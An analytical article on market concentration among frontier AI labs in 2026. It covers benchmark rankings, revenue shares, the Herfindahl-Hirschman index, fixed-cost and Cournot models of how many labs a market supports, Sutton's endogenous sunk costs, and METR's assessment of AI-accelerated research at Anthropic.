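# Competition and consolidation among frontier AI labs

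## The leading labs and how concentration is measured

A frontier AI lab is an organisation whose best model is at or close to the highest capability available at the time. Such models need enormous amounts of compute (the processing power of AI chips), and the cost of staying at the frontier rises every year. Labs cover it with sales, investors' money or the earnings of a parent company. If investors supply less, only a handful of labs might stay at the frontier, which could affect the range of research, safety, and who controls the strongest systems. Consolidation is a lasting fall in the number of independent frontier labs, whether they close, sell themselves or are absorbed by a larger firm. On a strict count, there are already few of these labs.

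### The labs and who pays for them

Which labs count as frontier labs depends on the tests used to rank them. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine sets of tasks into an Intelligence Index, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter. About 60% of the index rests on private tasks or withheld answers, which makes it harder for a lab to train its model on the test. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

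Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* covers the lower-ranked labs more fully. The version used here is from October 30, shortly before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

| Lab | Type | Best model on October 30, 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Division of a larger firm | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic | Independent company | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | Independent company | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
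| Meta | Division of a larger firm | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| Moonshot | Chinese start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Division of a larger firm | Grok 4.7 | 35 |
| Alibaba | Division of a larger Chinese firm | Qwen3.8 Max | 34 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese lab | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | Chinese lab | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the three labs at the frontier in the strict sense. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) identified the same three in October. Benaich invests in AI companies, though not obviously in a way that would bias this count. At the end of October, Meta was 9 points behind the leader and Moonshot was 13 behind. The remaining labs were more than 20 points behind, so calling them "near the frontier" is generous, at least on this test.

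The type of lab matters because it determines who the lab must persuade when it needs money. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, so they rely on revenue from customers and money from outside investors. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI, which SpaceX acquired, can seek funding from a parent company with other businesses. The Chinese labs vary. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company with its own model team, Moonshot is a venture-backed start-up, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

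The labs' rankings change quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index on October 27, Google's best model had 50 points, seven fewer than OpenAI's and eight fewer than Anthropic's. Three days later Google was first, and by November 17 it was third. Moonshot has lost ground since July, when its Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By late October its newest model was 12 points behind the leader.

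Some of Moonshot's decline may be due to changes in the test. Artificial Analysis had replaced several task sets in the meantime, and when it introduced the new ones, it reported that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published, so that others can run and modify it) had widened from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its parameters. The gap between the best model overall and the best model that anyone could download that day was 26 points.

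Other tests also produce different leaders. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. Benaich noted that in October Anthropic led the Intelligence Index while Google led Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. It is therefore much more certain which three labs are contending for first place than which one is ahead.

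### Four things that can be concentrated

Concentration at the AI frontier can refer to model capability, as in the rankings above, to revenue or usage, to the compute that labs run on, or to ownership of the labs. The frontier can be highly concentrated in one of these respects and less so in another, so calling it concentrated means little without specifying which. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is a competitive industry comes from people looking at different measures.

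Revenue is one measure of concentration. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent revenue over a full year, at a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. The two labs' combined figure had risen from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion. For the whole generative AI market, You and Bye rely on the research newsletter Exponential View, which estimated about $175 billion in June and a total approaching $200 billion by late August. The two labs' share is therefore a little above half of the August total. It is 60% of the June total, but that overstates their share because it compares their July and August revenue with an earlier, smaller market.

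That share is hard to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the part that the cloud provider passes on. If a customer paid $100 and the provider passed on $60, the sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only $60 to OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore smaller than it looks, but the published figures don't show by how much. Measuring Google's revenue from its models is a bigger difficulty. You and Bye found that every other dedicated model developer had revenue below $1 billion a year at last report, but Google and Meta are not dedicated developers, and much of their model revenue is mixed with revenue from search, cloud services and advertising. *AI companies*, a database from Epoch AI, the research organisation where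 You and Bye work, has focused its revenue data on firms like OpenAI and Anthropic, and it comes with a warning not to treat any single data point as completely reliable.

Capability and revenue can diverge widely, as they do in China. The country's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet in cyber capabilities, one of the few areas where Epoch AI has estimated how long the lag is, the best open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

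Usage is harder to measure than revenue. According to the economic consultancy Fideres, three chatbots (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude) together had about 91% of consumer use in 2026, up from some 85% the year before. The increase is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence because Fideres took them from a statistics page on a minor website. The combined share also does not show how the labs' positions differ by type of customer. Fideres describes OpenAI as still strong among consumers but overtaken by Anthropic among businesses that build on a model directly.

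Compute is even more concentrated, since many labs rent it from a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that three cloud providers held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and that Nvidia held 90% of the market for the graphics chips that train most models.

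Two labs can compete fiercely for customers and still share an investor, which a count of labs would not show. Fideres lists Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion to Anthropic and its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft, a longtime partner of OpenAI, has also invested in Anthropic. Holding a stake is not the same as having votes or board seats.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities usually boil market shares down to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's share as a percentage, square it, and add the squares:

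HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI ranges from near zero, in a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100²) in a monopoly. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index is higher when there are fewer firms and when their shares are more unequal.

In a hypothetical market, four labs hold shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest labs merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the HHI rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase of 400 is twice the product of the merging labs' shares, 2 × 20 × 10, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Lawyers can therefore calculate a merger's effect on the HHI from the merging labs' shares alone.

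Under the merger guidelines they issued in December 2023, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, a critique of the draft, objected that the agencies can rely on shares and concentration alone only in exceptional cases. The final text kept the thresholds. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) explains that this lowered the bar for concentration to where it had stood before 2010. The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies kept the guidelines under the second Trump administration. The invented merger is well above both thresholds, with an HHI of 3,400 and a rise of 400. The merging labs could still rebut the presumption with evidence that competition would survive.

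If *n* firms are of equal size, the HHI is 10,000/*n*, and any inequality between them raises it. A market of five firms therefore has an HHI of at least 2,000. This means that a market consisting only of three to five frontier labs would be "highly concentrated" under the guidelines, however the labs behaved.

The second is that the guidelines deal with mergers, but the index also rises when a firm closes. If the smallest of the four invented labs closes and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size, the remaining shares are about 44, 33 and 22, and the HHI is roughly 3,580. That is a larger increase than the merger produced, but there is no merger for anyone to challenge.

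Actual shares give only rough bounds on the HHI. If the three leading consumer models have 91% of use, the HHI is at least about 2,760, which is its value if they split that use evenly. With the 2025 figure of 85%, the minimum is about 2,410. The HHI for consumer use is therefore well above 1,800 even if the Fideres figure is off by several points. The result for revenue is less certain because it depends on the size of the market. Anthropic and OpenAI alone contribute about 1,900 points if the market is $175 billion and about 1,460 if it is $200 billion, before other companies' shares are added. The market size is an outside estimate, and what the market should include is open to dispute. For example, it could include or exclude application companies that resell a lab's model, and free open-weight models, which have many users but no sales.

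### Rivalry among a few

A high HHI does not show that firms have stopped competing. Two labs that each have half the market produce an HHI of 5,000, but if customers can switch in an afternoon and each lab has chips to spare, neither can raise its price without losing business to the other. Ten equal labs produce an HHI of only 1,000, yet all ten can raise prices if each lab's customers have built everything around its product. The outcome depends on how easily customers can switch and how easily suppliers can expand, which market shares don't measure.

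The AI model market has so far looked more like the first case. The OECD calls it "highly oligopolistic" but also describes leadership in quality and price as highly contested, with firms staying at the front for only a few months. Its quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers grew. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the model it replaced. Leads in capability have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's composite index for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw tougher competition and no consolidation in 2025.

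Short leads show that the leading labs overtake one another. They are much weaker evidence that a newcomer could join the group, which is what economists mean by a contestable market, so they don't establish that the small number of labs is harmless. Switching may also get harder. Fideres argues that a business can replace a model fairly easily, but not the workflows, connectors and trained staff that build up around it, so a rival would have to be much better to win the customer over. Fideres also concedes that capable AI could translate those workflows from one system to another and make switching easier again. Neither effect is large enough yet to show clearly in the figures.

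Over the past three years, labs cut prices and released models rapidly while investors were willing to fund several labs at once, including some far from the top of the rankings. Some of what looks like healthy competition may be investors subsidizing low prices for customers. If so, the rivalry is real, but both it and the number of labs depend on investor funding.

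## Why the cost of frontier models favours a small number of labs

Frontier labs depend on investors because most of the cost of a model comes before any customer pays for it. That cost is roughly the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion, so a lab with more customers spends less of it per customer. Economists expect industries with such costs to have few firms. The number depends largely on whether customers' spending on AI grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

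### What a lab pays for

A lab pays some costs once per model and others every time the model is used. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the AI market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) class pre-training as a one-time cost for each model. During this stage, the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less, and the lab pays for it once per area of application. Inference, which means running the finished model for customers, costs a little every time.

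*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public breakdown of development costs, though the models it covers, GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, are now old. It estimates the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model, by how much value the chips lose during the run. On that basis, GPT-4's run cost about $40 million, including energy. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, far more than the run because the chips stay useful for years afterwards. A newcomer has to raise the larger sum or find an owner willing to rent out the hardware.

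Labs train smaller trial models before the final run, and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. Across the four models, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost, including their shares in the company, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for 2–6%.

New labs pay more for staff than the leading labs do. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a new lab often has to offer higher pay to hire people away from the leaders. Training more researchers takes years.

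Nobody has published a good estimate of what frontier labs spend on data, but free data has become harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. That favours companies such as Google and Meta, which can train on material from their own platforms. Labs can also use models to generate training data, which replaces a data cost with a compute cost.

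Each inference request costs little, but the total cost is enormous. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of a unit of compute was falling fast, but use was growing faster, so total spending kept climbing. Even so, Anthropic spent about 50% more on compute to develop models than on compute to run them in 2025. Epoch AI puts its total spending that year at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. These figures are approximate because they come from company projections leaked to the press.

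Over five years, a large part of the cost of serving customers is also fixed, because a lab has to reserve chips years ahead, before it knows how many requests customers will make. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic's November stock market filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, while much of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models and has no long-term contract behind it. A lab can instead rent compute at short notice, but when Anthropic did that for $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026, it paid significantly more than under its long contracts.

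A finished training run is also a sunk cost, which the lab cannot recover if it leaves the market. Chips can go to another user, but few buyers want a model that newer ones have overtaken.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released, the latest at the end of 2023. The cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

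More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The two rates are consistent, since the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is a little over 5. Over three years, growth of 3.5-fold a year raises costs about 43-fold, compared with about 14-fold at the lower rate of 2.4.

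It is uncertain how closely the newest models follow the trend. Our World in Data, which charts estimates of training compute, notes that about half of all notable models have no estimate and that many of these are the newest leading models. The highest estimate so far is about 940 septillion calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

Total compute budgets are better documented. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion, about ninety times its average quarterly spending in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year, but Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

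These budgets cover inference as well as development, so part of their growth reflects more customers. They are still a better guide to what a rival has to match than the cost of any single training run. A lab that could pay for one frontier model but not for the next year's experiments would soon fall behind. Much of the money also has to be spent early. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A lab that rents avoids the upfront cost, but the owner needs to recover it through the rent.

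### Economies of scale and scope

High fixed costs and low running costs produce economies of scale, meaning that a lab's average cost per unit falls as it sells more. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and $2 to run for each standard batch of work. A lab that sells one billion batches has an average cost of $6 per batch. A lab that sells four billion has an average cost of $3, so it can undercut its smaller rival and still make a profit.

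Frontier labs also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday, so a lab doesn't need to pay for pre-training again each time it enters a new line of business.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from this cost structure, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Scarce chips, data and researchers push in the same direction, as does the advantage of starting early. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to build.

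When GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Korinek and Vipra treated the market's tendency to natural monopoly as an established fact. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and the tendency to natural monopoly as a growing force. As the investment required for a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. But better models also enlarge the market, and they considered it unclear whether the required investment or the size of the market would grow faster.

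Network effects are weaker for AI labs than for social networks and other digital platforms. Social networks drew users to a single site because each person benefited from others being there, but a person gains little directly from other people joining ChatGPT. Data from users helps a lab improve its models, but it is not the main source of improvement.

The natural monopoly argument shows that one lab could supply the market at the lowest total cost, since two labs pay for two training runs, but it doesn't show that only one lab will survive. Customers may pay enough to cover several training runs, and several labs may be willing to fund them. Korinek and Vipra cite xAI, which was founded in March 2023 and had a model in the top three of a leading ranking within 17 months, as evidence that anyone prepared to spend enough could enter. Staying near the top has proved harder, as xAI's low ranking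 in October 2026 shows.

### How many labs a market can carry

A simple model shows how the number of labs depends on the size of the market and the fixed cost. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on AI models each year, whatever the price. If the labs together supply a quantity Q, the price p must be S/Q. Each unit costs c to serve, and each lab chooses its own quantity q, for example by deciding how much chip capacity to put on sale, while taking its rivals' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Before fixed costs, a lab earns:

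profit = (S/Q − c) × q

If the lab sells one more unit, it receives the price of that unit, but the price of everything else it sells drops slightly. It therefore expands until the extra unit brings in only what it costs to serve:

p × (1 − q/Q) = c

With n equal labs, each lab's share q/Q is 1/n. The margin on each unit, p − c, is then p/n, so a lab keeps 1/n of its revenue after paying for inference. Its revenue is S/n, which leaves S/n² to cover the fixed cost F. New labs can enter as long as S/n² is at least F, and the market carries:

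n = √(S/F), rounded down to a whole number

The number of labs a market can support grows with the square root of its size because each extra lab takes sales from the others and lowers their margin on the sales they keep. Doubling the number of labs from five to ten therefore requires a market four times as large. The following numbers are invented.

| Case | Customer spending, S | Fixed cost per lab, F | √(S/F) | Labs |
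|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100bn | $4bn | 5.0 | 5 |
| Spending halves | $50bn | $4bn | 3.5 | 3 |
| Spending doubles, fixed cost quadruples | $200bn | $16bn | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both double | $200bn | $8bn | 5.0 | 5 |

The AI market can consolidate even while sales boom. When spending doubles and the fixed cost quadruples, the number of labs falls from five to three. With three labs, each has about $22 billion to cover a fixed cost of $16 billion. A fourth lab would cut that to $12.5 billion each, and all four would lose money.

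Real figures fit the model only loosely. Customers spend almost $200 billion a year on generative AI, by the earlier estimate, and Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on compute. If 40–60% of that goes to development (the 2025 figures imply about 60%), the fixed cost is $16–24 billion before staff, and √(S/F) is between 2.9 and 3.5, close to the three labs now at the frontier.

The match deserves little weight because the labs differ in size, some of the $200 billion goes to other companies, and labs are spending now to win a market they expect to be much larger.

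Growth rates are a better test because they bear on the question Korinek and Vipra left open. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. Training costs rose about 3.5 times a year. So far, revenue has at least kept pace with training costs, and under the model, there is no reason to expect fewer labs while that lasts. In the most recent quarter, however, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% while its compute expense rose nearly 80%, based on ratios published by the research firm Sacra. Part of that jump came from the high price of short-term compute, and one quarter is too little data to establish a trend.

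The number of labs the market can support also depends on how they compete. If labs had interchangeable models and spare chips, and competed on price alone, they would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of inference. No lab would then recover its fixed cost, so the market could support only one. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to it. Labs can charge more if their models differ or their customers find it hard to leave, so the same market can support more of them.

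### When firms choose their own fixed costs

The formula treats F as given, but labs decide how much to spend on training. They choose to use five times as much compute each year because a better model attracts customers and because their rivals are doing the same.

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) distinguishes between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. In some industries, the cost of entry is exogenous, meaning that technology sets it. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and spending more on it wouldn't make the salt noticeably better. As the market for salt grows, it has room for more producers. In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on research to improve their product or advertising to promote it. These endogenous costs tend to rise as the market grows.

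The larger the market, the less likely it is that many small labs can coexist. If fifty labs each had 2% of the market, one of them could spend ten times as much as the others on a better model. If enough customers switched to it, the investment would pay off, and the other labs would have to match its spending or settle for the remaining customers. In a market twice as large, the better model would cost no more to develop, but the customers it attracted would be worth twice as much, so each lab would have more reason to outspend the others.

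In the formula, this means F grows with S. If competition drives each lab to spend 4% of the whole market on development, F is 0.04 × S and n is √(1/0.04), which is 5 whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion. Sutton made the more cautious claim that concentration has a lower limit, which doesn't fall towards zero as the market grows. He left open how far above that limit an industry would end up.

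He tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, could be much more fragmented in larger markets, but in industries that advertised heavily, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few firms kept large shares even in the largest countries. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though advertising cereal is very different from training AI models.

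In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended the argument to research spending and found an exception. If an industry consists of many separate products, research on one wins few customers from the others, and the industry can stay fragmented however much its firms spend. A better general model can win customers in programming, law and medicine at once, and these economies of scope put frontier AI closer to the industries that become concentrated. If buyers came to prefer specialised models for each field, the exception would apply and the market would have room for more labs.

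### Whether buyers pay for the best model

Sutton's mechanism works only if enough customers switch to a better product or pay more for it. If a cheaper model meets their needs, outspending rivals on training is a waste of money.

For long tasks, a small difference in model quality can be worth a lot. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks, and one that is right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. A company that uses AI to write software may gladly pay double for the first model, while someone who wants a short email polished would hardly notice the difference.

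Anthropic's sales suggest that many businesses do have demanding work. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the twelve months to September 2026, and that net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic was also willing to pay extra for short-term compute, which would make little sense if it expected those customers to accept weaker models. None of this shows how much of their spending is for quality, though, since they may have found more uses for AI.

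The revenue gap between American and Chinese firms is much wider than the capability gap, which is consistent with a large premium for the best model. But the comparison can't establish the size of that premium. Chinese firms also face distrust abroad, and several give their models away, so they would probably earn less even with equally good models.

There seems to be some limit on what buyers will pay. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the reductions removed about a tenth of the growth the company would otherwise have had. Anthropic appears to be under pressure from rivals, but its customers don't appear to be leaving for whatever is cheapest.

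Sutton's theory therefore seems to fit the market for difficult work, but fits routine work poorly. This matters because only buyers of difficult work pay for frontier training. If buyers accounting for half of a $200 billion market were content with cheaper models, the frontier labs would be competing for $100 billion. With a fixed cost of $16 billion each, √(S/F) would fall from 3.5 to 2.5, leaving room for two labs instead of three, even if total spending on AI stayed the same. Labs could reduce F by training smaller models, but those that have already committed to years of compute could not do so quickly.

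## Whether a lead grows or erodes

The estimate that the market can support two or three labs treats them as equals. In practice one lab is usually ahead, and its lead can bring it money, data and research help that its rivals lack. If these advantages build on each other, a market that could support three labs could still end up with one. If rivals can copy the leader within a few months, its lead fades, along with the income that was supposed to fund its next model.

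### How a lead can feed on itself

In the most familiar feedback loop, a lab with a better model attracts more customers, spends their money on compute, and uses the compute to build a better model. Investors speed this up by funding labs with fast-growing sales long before those sales cover costs. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two labs started with equal revenue and grew at those rates for two years, the faster-growing one would end up with about eight times the revenue of the other.

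Anthropic has not kept up that pace. Its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 compounds to slightly less than fivefold a year. The revenue loop also gives a leader little protection against a rival that doesn't depend on model sales, such as Google, which can pay for Gemini out of its advertising income.

Usage also yields data. When a programmer rejects a model's code or asks for a correction, the lab learns which answer was better and can train on it, if the customer's contract allows. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback could help closed labs pull ahead of open-weight models. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses much of this feedback to other companies that run the model. This effect is plausible but unproven, because labs disclose very little about how much the data improves their models.

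Customers may then build their work around one supplier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's cloud platform Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, so they were probably experimenting with the others. On OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly from older versions and little from other labs' models.

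Neither finding proves that customers are stuck. They may simply like the product, and Azure offered few closed models besides OpenAI's at the time.

AI can also speed up AI research. A lab's models write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model helps the lab finish the next one sooner. This loop can start as soon as the model works, whereas the others need customers. Until recently, most of the evidence came from the labs themselves. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued that this implies coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

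### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a much closer study of the research loop. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

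The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said that drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other labs' models. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

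METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Claude was not running the research on its own, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

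To double the pace of progress, AI has to do much more than double researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a rough calculation. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, the contribution from algorithmic efficiency must triple to three.

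Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up and so gives a range of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour must now increase perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's relies on an assumed formula and the staff's on their impressions of their own productivity.

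The formula also shows why AI researchers alone may not secure a lead. Nine times the labour only triples the pace, while nine times as much of both labour and experimental compute would raise it ninefold. A lab with capable AI but few chips therefore gains much less than one that has capable AI and many chips, so the research loop favours labs that can already afford compute.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose future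 access to companies by criticising redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the company knows something useful about speeding up research that its rivals don't.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended stock market filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

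The main limitation for judging competition is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much, Anthropic has not gained on them. The research loop widens a lead only when the leader gets more help from its AI than rivals get from theirs, and the published assessment doesn't show whether that is happening.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A lab can strengthen the research loop by using a model internally before selling it. Suppose a lab spends two months doing research with a new model, then releases it, and rivals match it three months later. Measured from the public release, the lab's lead is three months, but its actual lead is five. During the first two months, rivals can't use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, and the lab can run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. If the lab is also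 progressing twice as fast as before, it gets as much done in those five months as it used to in ten.

Labs already have models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability, with a model called Mythos, and growth at the old rate otherwise. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. Including the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

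Anthropic first released Mythos to a small group of companies because it was worried about cyberattacks. The OECD cites this release as an example of how selective access can favour large incumbents. Rationed access also gives a lab power over its customers and denies rivals a model they could learn from.

A lab that holds a model back, however, loses revenue that would help pay for compute. Anthropic has almost $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, so it can hardly afford to keep its best models to itself for long. A rival with an equally good model could also release it first and take the customers. Secrecy therefore suits a lab with a comfortable lead or a rich parent company. It will become more tempting for all labs if AI takes over more of the research, because each month of exclusive use would then be worth more.

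### How followers catch up

Followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek developed R1 at a fraction of the cost of other leading models and charged users about a tenth as much. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters and a paper on its methods, so other labs could use the methods without redoing its experiments. Even a lab that publishes nothing helps its rivals by releasing a successful model, because the release shows them which line of research is worth funding.

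Staff who leave also take knowledge to other labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Departing researchers can't lawfully take code or confidential documents, but they remember which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer a lot of compute. Less knowledge may spread this way if AI does more of the research, because departing employees can't take the lab's internal models with them.

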